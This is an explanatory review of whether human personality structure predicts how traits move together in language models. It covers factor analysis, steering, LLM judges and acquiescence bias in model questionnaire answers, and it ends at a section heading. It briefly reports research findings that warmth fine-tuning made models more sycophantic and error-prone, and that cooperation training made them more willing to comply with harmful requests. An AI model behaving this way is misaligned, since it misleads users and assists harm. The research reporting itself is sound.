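# Human personality structure as a model for how traits move together in language models

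## Background: traits, correlations and factors

Personality psychology studies how people differ and which of their differences go together. For example, talkative people tend to seek company, and tidy people tend to arrive on time. Similarly, when developers train a large language model to be warmer or more cautious, its other dispositions often shift too, and developers would like to predict which ones. Psychologists have spent about a century studying which traits group together in people, but whether the same groups appear in models is an open question.

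Warmth is a well-studied case. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o) on real conversations with the replies rewritten in a friendlier style. On questions with checkable answers, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user's message also contained a false belief, the difference was 11 points. Fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style had no such effect, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Warmth therefore probably caused the extra errors, although the two styles may also differ in other ways. People do something similar when they soften a hard truth to keep a friendship.

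In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested whether human data can forecast such side effects. They raised one trait at a time in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and scored each altered model on all 24 traits. The untargeted traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast these changes from known correlations between human traits. After fine-tuning on examples, the forecast and measured changes correlated at 0.32, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the changes and 0 means no relation. Some forecasts had the wrong sign. For example, models trained to be cooperative became more willing to comply with harmful requests, when the forecast was that they would become less willing. Human trait correlations therefore predict some of the changes in these three models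 but leave most of the variation unexplained.

### Traits and questionnaires

A trait is a tendency to behave, think or feel in a certain way that is fairly stable across time and situations. Psychologists usually measure traits with questionnaires. Each item is a short statement, such as "I am the life of the party", which the respondent rates, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The trait score is the mean of the ratings on all the items written for that trait.

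Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less of the trait. "I don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed for extraversion, so on a 1-to-5 rating scale the scorer subtracts the rating from 6 before averaging, which turns a 2 into a 4. Such items guard against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with everything. If someone answers 4 to all ten items and none is reverse-keyed, the score is 4. If five are reverse-keyed, those five count as 2 and the score is 3, the midpoint.

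Socially desirable responding is the habit of choosing whichever answer makes the respondent look good. Reverse-keying does not protect against it, because the flattering answer flips along with the item. Both habits can distort individual scores. They can also distort the apparent structure of personality, because a habit that affects every item can make unrelated traits look related.

### From correlations to factors

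A correlation measures how closely two traits rise and fall together across a set of individuals. To compute it, we express each person's two scores in standard deviations above or below the average, multiply them, and average the products over everyone. The result ranges from −1 to +1. Its square is the share of variance the two traits have in common, so traits with a correlation of 0.6 share 36% of their variance, while traits with a correlation of 0.1 share only 1%.

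A questionnaire that covers 24 traits yields 276 pairwise correlations, too many to take in at once. Factor analysis condenses them into a few dimensions, called factors. A trait's loading on a factor is how strongly the two are related. When the factors do not correlate with each other, the loading is the trait's correlation with the factor. An invented example with four traits shows how the method works and where the analyst has to make a choice.

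| | Sociable | Talkative | Organised | Punctual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Talkative | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Organised | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Punctual | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

An analyst first finds the single dimension that accounts for the most variance, then the best dimension at right angles to it, and so on. Each dimension has an eigenvalue, which is the variance it accounts for, in units where each trait has a variance of 1. Here the eigenvalues are 1.8, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 4, the number of traits. The first dimension therefore accounts for 1.8/4, or 45% of the variance, and the second for 35%. The last two each account for less variance than a single trait, so an analyst would normally drop them. With real data, it is less obvious which dimensions to drop. A common aid is parallel analysis, which keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue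 exceeds what random data of the same size would produce.

All four traits load 0.67 on the first factor, which looks like a general dimension running from unsociable and disorganised to sociable and organised. On the second factor, the two sociable traits and the two organised traits load with opposite signs. The analyst can rotate the two factors, which means turning the pair of axes while the traits stay where they are. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the loadings on the right of this table.

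| Trait | First factor, unrotated | Second factor, unrotated | First factor, rotated | Second factor, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Talkative | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Organised | 0.67 | −0.59 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Punctual | 0.67 | −0.59 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Share of variance | 45% | 35% | 40% | 40% |

After rotation there are two factors, one for sociability and one for orderliness, and no general dimension. The rotated and unrotated solutions fit the data equally well. Each accounts for 80% of the variance in every trait and implies a correlation of 0.1 between being sociable and being punctual. The same data can be described as one general dimension or as two groups, and no further calculation on this table will settle which is right. Most analysts prefer the rotation with the simplest structure, in which each trait loads highly on one factor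 and close to zero on the rest. Varimax, the rotation that Hunter and colleagues used, is designed to produce this structure while keeping the factors uncorrelated, whereas oblique rotations let them correlate.

The choice of description can mislead people who use it to make predictions. A developer who looks only at the unrotated first column might expect a model trained to be more sociable to become noticeably more punctual, even though the correlation between sociability and punctuality is 0.1.

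(The figures above come from principal components, the simplest method of extraction. Methods that first set aside the variance peculiar to each trait give lower loadings, 0.59 and 0.50 before rotation, in the same pattern.)

### Comparing two sets of loadings

To ask whether a factor found in models is the same as one found in people, researchers need a measure of how similar two columns of loadings are. The standard one is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of trait i on the two factors, then

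φ(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between two columns of factor loadings, treated as vectors. It runs from −1 to +1, and multiplying all the loadings in one column by a positive constant leaves it unchanged, so it compares the pattern of the loadings rather than their overall size. By convention, a coefficient of at least 0.85 indicates a fair match, and factors with a coefficient of 0.95 or more are considered equivalent. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, describe such cut-offs as mostly rules of thumb. Proposed cut-offs have ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, and the ones now in common use come from comparing coefficients with expert judgements.

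The coefficient also comes out high almost automatically when nearly all the loadings are positive. Lovik and colleagues cite an all-positive set of loadings whose congruence with any reordering of itself never falls below 0.67. This matters for claims about a general factor, on which nearly everything loads positively. The coefficient can also be misleadingly low. If one research team reverses its reverse-keyed items before the analysis and another does not, the same factor can look like a mismatch. Rotation can also lower the coefficient. In the four-trait example, the first factor before rotation and the first factor after it have a congruence of only 0.75, below the usual floor, although they describe identical data. A low value may therefore reflect two analysts' choices rather than a difference between two populations.

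### The candidate structures

Psychologists have proposed several structures for human personality, and each could in principle describe models too:

- The Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (called emotional stability when reversed).
- HEXACO: six factors, with honesty-humility added and agreeableness and emotionality redrawn.
- A general factor of personality: one dimension on which the socially desirable ends of all the broad traits load together.
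- The dark triad: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, measured as traits in the general population. The dark core is the common dimension that some researchers propose beneath them.
- The interpersonal circumplex: a circle with two axes, agency (dominance against submission) and communion (warmth against coldness).

### How developers change a model's traits

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting base model can continue text but has no consistent manner as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on much less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce example answers; Hunter and colleagues used only 50 per trait. Preference training instead uses comparisons between answers to make the preferred kind more likely. A related method, GRPO, samples several answers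 to the same prompt, scores each one, and shifts the model towards those that scored above the group's average. Hunter and colleagues used the score for the target trait as the reward.

Training all of a model's weights takes a lot of computing power, so researchers often train an adapter, a small set of added weights, instead. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the warmth study, reports using LoRA for its four open-weight models.

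An adapter is easy to scale, combine with others or remove because it amounts to a difference between two sets of weights. Researchers call this difference, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, a task vector. *WeaveRec* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, explains that subtracting the original weights from those of a model with its adapter attached leaves the adapter. *Personality Vector* (2025) adds such differences to a model to shift its personality traits.

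In prompting, the developer writes a standing instruction, called the system prompt, or places a few example answers before the user's question, without changing the model's weights. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to ask Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B to be warm. Accuracy also fell with this method, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning.

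Steering works inside the model as it runs. While processing text, a model holds a long list of numbers at each layer, its activations. Steering adds a chosen direction to them:

h ← h + αr

Here h is the activation at some layer, r is the direction for a trait, and α is the strength, which can be negative. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found such directions in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, recorded its activations when it played those characters, and used regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. Adding the extraversion direction reliably changed which statements the model picked from a fixed list. It had little effect on open-ended writing, and at strengths above about 0.4 the output became gibberish.

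Steering can also act on the weights, by adding a scaled task vector. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the main limitation of both forms of steering is the assumption that each attribute has its own separable direction. Where directions overlap, adding one also adds some of another, so an untargeted trait may move. The evidence on overlap is mixed. Frising and Balcells found roughly perpendicular directions for the Big Five traits, but *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the directions depended on one another.

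### How researchers score a model

Researchers can score a model's traits by giving it a questionnaire written for humans or a multiple-choice test built for models. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave human questionnaires to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, all now old. They presented each item separately and took the rating that the model found most probable as its answer. One model under one prompt gives only one set of scores, and a correlation needs many, so they repeated the test 1,250 times per model with varied wordings and short invented biographies. The "individuals" in their correlations are therefore prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a multiple-choice test called TRAIT, in which the score is the fraction of well-formed answers that pick the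 high-trait option.

The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a second model, an LLM judge, rate the text against written instructions. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna first decided whether an answer gave any evidence about the trait, and then rated the trait from 0 to 100. The researchers converted these ratings to log odds, which stretches the scale near its ends, and divided by the standard deviation of the trait's scores across a model and its altered versions. One unit on the resulting scale, called logit-z, is therefore one standard deviation. For example, harmful compliance rose by 0.84 logit-z after cooperation training.

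Using a language model as a judge avoids the habits people and models show when answering questionnaires, but the judge can have its own biases. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rated 1,200 of the same answers and agreed closely with the first (a rank correlation of 0.92 overall, and between 0.69 and 0.95 for single traits). The two models may still share a mistaken idea of what a trait such as humility looks like in writing, and the researchers compared the ratings with human ones only in spot checks.

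## Three meanings of "these traits go together"

Someone who remarks that kindness and honesty go together could mean any of three things:

- (a) Differences: people who are kinder than others also tend to be more honest than others.
- (b) Change: when one person becomes kinder, that person also becomes more honest.
- (c) Impressions: observers, and the language they use, treat kindness and honesty as belonging together.

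Each claim has a counterpart in language models, and researchers test each one differently.

| Claim | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Differences | Correlate trait scores across many people | Score many existing models and correlate the scores across models |
| (b) Change | Follow people over time, or change one trait on purpose and measure the others | Fine-tune a model on one trait and measure the shifts in the others |
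| (c) Impressions | Ask which traits people expect to find together, or which trait words seem similar | Compare the directions that represent different traits in a model's activations |

The Big Five and most of its rivals summarise how people differ from one another. A developer about to fine-tune a model wants to know how its traits will change. Hunter and colleagues tested forecasts that used differences between people to predict changes in models. These forecasts therefore extrapolated from differences to changes as well as from people to models.

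A correlation of 0.3 between traits A and B means that people one standard deviation above average on A are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on B. The correlation alone does not determine how B changes when someone's A changes. If A causes B and nothing else links them, raising A by one standard deviation raises B by 0.3 standard deviations on average. If the traits are correlated only because upbringing shapes both, or only because B causes A, changing A alone leaves B unchanged.

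Models can show the same gap. Suppose careful developers train their models to be both polite and accurate, while careless developers train for neither. Politeness and accuracy will then correlate across models, but training one model to be more polite might not make it more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate.

### Why structure between people may not hold within a person

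The relation within each person can be the opposite of the relation between people. Here are invented scores for how organised and how stressed three people were in each of three weeks.

| Person | Week 1 (organised, stressed) | Week 2 | Week 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 3, 7 |
| Ben | 5, 4 | 6, 5 | 7, 6 | 6, 5 |
| Cara | 8, 2 | 9, 3 | 10, 4 | 9, 3 |

People who are more organised on average are less stressed on average, and the correlation is −1. But all three people are more stressed in the weeks when they are more organised than usual, perhaps because being organised takes effort. Within each person, the correlation is +1. Anyone who used the averages to advise Ann to get organised would predict the wrong effect on her stress, at least in the short run.

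*Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* traces the divide to two traditions in psychology. Wundt, Helmholtz and Fechner studied processes inside the individual, while Galton, Cattell and Spearman studied how individuals differ. Spearman also pioneered factor analysis, which psychologists have mostly applied to differences between people.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that results from one tradition do not automatically carry over to the other. His argument uses ergodicity, a concept he borrowed from thermodynamics, according to MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*. In a sealed box of gas at a constant temperature, the average speed of all the molecules at one instant equals the average speed of a single molecule over a long time. A process is ergodic when statistics across individuals match statistics across time in this way. For this to hold,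 every individual must follow the same process, and the statistical properties of that process must stay constant over time.

Molenaar and Campbell argue in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that analyses of differences between people apply to a single person only when such conditions hold, which is rare. Otherwise, researchers need to study how each person varies. A lasting change in a trait violates the constancy requirement because it shifts the person's average. Growing up, therapy and fine-tuning all produce such changes. Under Molenaar's argument, the two structures could still coincide for particular traits, but researchers have to check whether they do.

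Tracking people over time also does not show whether changing one trait changes another. If someone's sociability and cheerfulness rise and fall together, a new job may be affecting both. Fine-tuning deliberately targets one trait, so the closest human comparison is people who set out to change a trait.

### How people expect traits to cluster

Most people who hear that a stranger is generous will guess that she is also kind. Psychologists call a person's network of such expectations an implicit personality theory, because people rely on it without ever spelling it out. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, summarise the classic research. In 1968 Rosenberg and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling to people's judgements of how similar trait words are. This method arranges the words on a map so that similar ones lie close together.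 Two axes organised the map, one running from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Schneider reviewed this line of research in 1973 under the name implicit personality theory, and psychologists now usually call the axes warmth and competence. (Both axes have a good end and a bad end, which also matters for the debate about a general factor.)

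These expectations could distort the evidence about differences between people, because most of that evidence consists of ratings. The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade proposed a strong version of this worry, the systematic distortion hypothesis. On their view, people who rate others from memory mistake traits that are similar in meaning for traits that occur together.

*Personality Traits* (Romer and Revelle, 1984) sets out the evidence for the hypothesis before criticising it. Shweder and D'Andrade had reviewed seven studies in which observers recorded behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. The correlations among the memory ratings closely followed the similarities in meaning between the categories (0.75 on average). The correlations among the recorded behaviours were only weakly related to those similarities (0.26) and to the correlations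 among the memory ratings (about 0.25). Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways, but doubted that those differences are organised into the traits that observers report.

One of the data sets came from Newcomb's 1931 study of boys at a summer camp. Romer and Revelle reproduce the correlations among five behaviours related to extraversion in 30 boys. In the records that observers made at the time, loud expressions of delight or disapproval barely correlated with talking a lot at the table (0.08). In the later ratings, the same two behaviours correlated at 0.92. Across all ten pairs, the correlations average 0.16 in the records and 0.76 in the ratings.

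Romer and Revelle replied that the method of recording could explain the gap. Newcomb's observers recorded one category at a time, so a remark filed under "dominant" did not also count as "extraverted", even if it was both. Categories that overlap in meaning then look unrelated in the records. Memory ratings avoid this problem because the observer rates each person on every trait.

To test this, they gave eight graduate students 32 short descriptions of eight imaginary men. Four students chose the one trait that best fitted each description, and the other four rated each description on all eight traits. Afterwards, everyone rated the men from memory. The researchers then compared the trait correlations from each stage with the pattern expected from the words' meanings.

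| Tables compared | Students who chose one trait | Students who rated all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings and immediate judgements | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Meanings and memory ratings | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate judgements and memory ratings | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had interpreted as distortion reappeared when the students chose one trait, but not when they rated every trait from the start. This is good evidence that the recording method can make memory look more distorted than it is. It is weaker evidence that traits cluster in real behaviour, because the sample was tiny, the imaginary men were designed to behave consistently, and the descriptions already contained trait words, as in "Rick was self-confident at the meeting".

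Ratings probably reflect both behaviour and expectations. Berman and Kenny (1976), in *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, found that people's assumptions about which traits occur together biased their ratings. The bias was about the same size whether people gave their ratings immediately or after a delay, so faulty memory cannot be the whole explanation. It also stayed about the same at different levels of actual correlation between the traits. The wording may matter too. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, distinguish verbs for particular acts from trait adjectives, and propose that similarity in meaning does not affect ratings made with the verbs. The language model studies below mostly use adjectives.

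*Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) lists five reasons why two ratings may correlate. Two concern the person being rated. A single cause may produce both characteristics, as a brain injury can produce headaches and dizziness, or one characteristic may lead to the other, as when someone who gets into fights keeps losing jobs. The other three concern the rater. Raters may use two words for the same behavior, as when "punctual" and "reliable" both describe how late someone tends to be. Raters who like someone may rate that person as more joyful and less jealous. And some raters agree with almost any statement. A correlation between questionnaire scores, the usual evidence for claim (a), may therefore be partly due to what claim (c) describes. The same problem could arise when an LLM judge rates several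 traits from one answer.

### The geometry of traits inside a model

Language models learn from text people wrote, so they could plausibly absorb people's expectations about traits. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing a table built from human ratings with one built from a model's activations.

The human table came from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. The researchers started with about 77 million ratings. They removed scales that described age, appearance or occupation and scales on which few characters had extreme scores. The remaining data covered 2,000 characters and 414 scales. For each character and scale, they averaged the ratings, typically from about 26 people. They then correlated every pair of scales across the characters. If characters rated as brave also tend to be rated as loyal, the entry for that pair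 is high.

For the model table they used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They did not fine-tune it. They extracted a direction for each trait in five steps:

1. Another model wrote ten everyday situations in which people at opposite ends of the scale would behave differently.
2. The researchers prompted Qwen to play a character known for one end of the scale, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. They used the five characters with the most extreme ratings at each end, and collected three answers per character and situation.
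3. An LLM judge scored the answers, and the researchers kept those that clearly expressed one end.
4. They averaged Qwen's activations at layer 20 over the answers for each end.
5. They subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction of 3,584 numbers.

This worked for 385 of the scales. The researchers then correlated the directions with one another, which gave a table of the same shape as the human one.

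Across the 73,920 pairs of scales that the two tables share, their entries correlated at 0.77. When the researchers shuffled the trait labels, the correlation stayed close to zero. The correlation was still 0.71 after they removed pairs within clusters of scales that the human raters treated as almost interchangeable, so the agreement does not come only from near-synonyms such as "kind" and "caring". The agreement was weakest for scales that hardly apply to most characters, such as Coke versus Pepsi.

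Two dimensions accounted for 59% of the variance in the model's trait directions. The larger one (37%) separated scales such as knowledgeable versus ignorant and diligent versus lazy, and the smaller one (22%) separated scales such as warm versus cold and forgiving versus vengeful. These look like the competence and warmth axes that Rosenberg and colleagues found, although the match was judged from the scales with the highest loadings, not from a congruence coefficient. The two axes also miss a lot of detail, since it took 21 dimensions to account for 90% of the variance.

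The character names complicate the result. A prompt to play Petyr Baelish brings in his ambition and disloyalty as well as his cunning, so the direction for "cunning" may pick up those traits too. The human table records the same combinations, because people rated the same characters. Geng and colleagues therefore repeated the extraction with only the trait word in the prompt. On the 220 scales for which every version of the prompt worked, the correlation was 0.635 without character names and 0.775 with them. The squared correlation is therefore 40% without names and 60% with them. A substantial match remains without the names, but the headline figure probably owes something to what Qwen learned about particular characters. (Geng and colleagues added names for a practical reason. With the trait word alone, Qwen often failed to act out harmful traits, and this ruled out a third of the morally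 loaded scales.)

The directions also worked on text that wasn't used to build them. Geng and colleagues took lines of dialogue from 256 other characters and compared Qwen's activations on those lines with each trait direction to get a personality profile for each character. Across all 385 scales, the median correlation between a character's profile and the human ratings was 0.33. The match was worst for characters whose way of talking doesn't reflect their personality. For example, Little John's blunt lines produced a cold and selfish profile, while people rate him as a warm companion.

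This study isolates claim (c) unusually well. Ratings of living people may reflect behaviour the rater has seen, but a fictional character's behaviour is all invented by a writer, who also had expectations about traits. A match between the two tables therefore shows that Qwen represents traits in roughly the way people imagine them. It does not show how traits cluster in real people or in Qwen's own behaviour as an assistant. Geng and colleagues also point out that they tested only one model and did not test whether it uses this geometry when it generates text.

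### Adjectives and role-played questionnaires

An earlier paper, *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024), looked for the Big Five in the words that models use to describe people. Suh and colleagues gave 208 personal stories to Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral models, which are all now old. They asked for one adjective to describe each story's writer and recorded the probability of each of 100 trait adjectives. A factor-like analysis of these probabilities gave five dimensions that together accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and the researchers matched each one to a Big Five trait.

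The result is partly circular because GPT-4 wrote each story for a character who was high or low on each of the Big Five, so the characters differed along those five dimensions from the outset. The match is also loose in places. None of the ten adjectives that load highest on the supposed openness dimension is an openness adjective, and the top three are "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn". The study shows that these models can recover Big Five differences from a story, but it is not independent evidence that the models organise personality into five factors.

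Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, instead used real answers from 816 Chinese adults to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine other questionnaires on topics such as stress, anxiety and resilience. They gave each person's Big Five answers to language models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, and prompted each model to answer the other questionnaires as that person. The researchers then compared the correlations between scales in the role-played answers with those in the real answers.

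The two sets of correlations matched closely, with an R-squared above 0.88, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a straight line. A baseline that used only the similarity in meaning between questionnaire items reached 0.52, so the models draw on more than that similarity. Liu and colleagues call this genuine psychological reasoning, but the models' training data may also have included published findings about how these well-known questionnaires correlate.

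The models also exaggerated. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the role-played correlations were about 1.4 times as strong as the real ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people answer carelessly and models do not, and that random error weakens correlations. The standard formula for this effect is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. Liu and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.75 for the human answers and 0.87 for the models' answers. If we plug in these averages, the difference would make the models' correlations about 1.16 times as strong (0.87/0.75). Even perfectly reliable answers would only make them 1.33 times as strong (1/0.75). This is a rough calculation, since reliability varies between scales and the usual estimates miss some kinds of error. Still, noise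 probably explains only part of the exaggeration. The rest may have the same source as the inflated ratings at Newcomb's summer camp: a judgement based on an idea of a person is tidier than the person.

### From impressions to change

The studies by Geng and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues provide good evidence for claim (c) in models. Language models encode in detail which traits people believe go together, and can use this when they play a character. Neither study changed a model's own traits, so neither tests claim (b).

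Impressions could still matter more for models than for people. Observers' expectations don't make a kind person honest, but a model learned to write from text full of such expectations. If training on kind answers makes it write like a kind character, it may also take on the other traits expected of that character. Researchers could test this by measuring the overlap between pairs of trait directions, fine-tuning on one trait from each pair, and checking whether the overlap predicts how much the other trait shifts. Adapter studies, which train one trait at a time, provide the fine-tuning half of this test.

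Such predictions would probably be useful but unreliable. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, cooperation training made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, which few people would expect.

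## Whether questionnaires measure traits in models at all

Many researchers who study whether traits move together in models measure those traits with questionnaires written for people. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Those answers are little evidence of whether it is neurotic, but they suggest a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much of the difference between models comes from such a bias and how much from traits.

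### A formula for a single answer

Meyer and colleagues describe the answer of respondent i to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5) and θᵢ is the respondent's trait level. The keying kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias bᵢ is positive if the respondent leans towards the high end of the scale, and εᵢⱼ is random noise.

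Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. With k = +1 the midpoints cancel, so the mean answer to the forward items is θ + b. With k = −1, the mean answer to the reverse items is 2m − θ + b. The trait pushes the two means in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Half the difference between the means therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

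trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean)/2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean)/2 − m

A model with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8 would have a trait estimate of 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, barely above the midpoint, and a bias of (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. A researcher who used only the forward items would report a high score of 4.2, while one who used only the reverse items would subtract 3.8 from 6 and report a low score of 2.2.

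The formula also gives a test for a whole group of respondents. The constant 2m does not affect a covariance, so

Cov(forward mean, reverse mean) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

because the two cross terms, Cov(θ, b) and −Cov(b, θ), cancel. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it is positive.

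### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models, each in its default state, without a persona. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. They presented each item in a fresh conversation. Human answers came from an existing data set of 20,993 people.

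| Trait | Forward-reverse correlation, models | Forward-reverse correlation, people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

If trait and bias are independent and noise is negligible, the share of variance due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation in the table. That share is 81 to 90% in models and 9 to 16% in people. (These percentages are the correlations on a different scale, so they do not add separate evidence.)

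The result held up in several checks. When the five models that gave the same number to every item were excluded, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, which models often mishandle, made almost no difference. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The ten proprietary models had weaker positive correlations, but there were too few of them for a separate statistical test. Their typical bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the human median for openness and extraversion.

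Models can have a trait even when its variance across them is small, as would happen if every developer trained for the same level of agreeableness. In this study, however, most trait estimates were near the midpoint regardless of which trait the items were about, so the questionnaire probably registered no clear trait in many of these models.

### How bias creates or hides a factor

A questionnaire score mixes trait and bias in proportions that depend on the keying. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, then after the usual flipping

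score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

A balanced scale (p = 0.5) cancels the bias, while a scale with only forward items adds all of it to the score. The next table applies this to two invented traits, each with a variance of 1. The bias affects both scales equally and has a variance of 4, so it accounts for 80% of the total variance.

| True correlation between the traits | Keying of the two scales | Observed correlation |
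|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both forward | 0.80 |
| 0 | One forward, one reverse | −0.80 |
| 0 | Both balanced | 0 |
| 0.5 | One forward, one balanced | 0.22 |
| −0.5 | Both forward | 0.70 |

In the first row, bias makes two unrelated traits look almost interchangeable. Five such scales would yield a single factor that accounts for 84% of the variance, even though none of the traits are related. In the fourth row, bias hides more than half of a real relation, and in the last row it reverses one. A researcher who finds that a model's Big Five scores collapse into one dimension should therefore check whether neuroticism loads positively or negatively on it. A model that tends to agree with any statement scores high on both neuroticism and agreeableness when both scales are forward-keyed, whereas a model that picks flattering answers scores low on neuroticism.

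Meyer and colleagues found this dependence on keying in real data from 29 personality and risk-taking scales and tasks. Items within an instrument correlated less strongly as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (a correlation of −0.95 across instruments, against −0.41 in people). Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of consistency, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a well-measured trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero.

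### Models lean in both directions

The usual response bias in people is acquiescence, which is a particular concern in samples with little schooling. Early work found the same bias in models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now old, to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with those of about a million people. Its measure of "agree bias", which is twice the b in the formula above, was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models.

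Other studies found a lean towards "no", or no lean that the models shared. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, classification questions about legal texts. When he replaced a neutral English question ("valid" or "void"?) with a yes/no question ("is this clause valid?"), answers equivalent to "no" became 31 to 203% more common. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then had the opposite meaning. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

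The models tested by Meyer and colleagues also leaned in both directions, so sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is unlikely to be a general explanation. Social desirability, the tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good, cannot explain the bias either. The desirable answer flips with the item's keying, so the formula counts it as part of the trait. Some of the remaining trait variance in models may therefore come from social desirability.

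### When a prompt supplies the personality

Serapio-García and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with the same 300-item questionnaire. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) reports that they found reliable and valid scores for larger instruction-tuned models. The two findings are compatible because Serapio-García and colleagues compared the same model under many prompts, while Meyer and colleagues compared different models without personas. A prompt that describes a personality can create far more trait variance than exists between default models.

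Personas do not guarantee a human structure, though. Sühr and colleagues also gave their three models 100 short personas, with lines such as "I love to hike", and a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. In people, forward and reverse items for a trait load on the same factor with opposite signs. GPT-4 showed this pattern only to a limited degree, the other two models did not show it, and none of the three produced five clean factors. The personas said little about traits, so bias may have affected the answers more than the personas did.

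### What better instruments control

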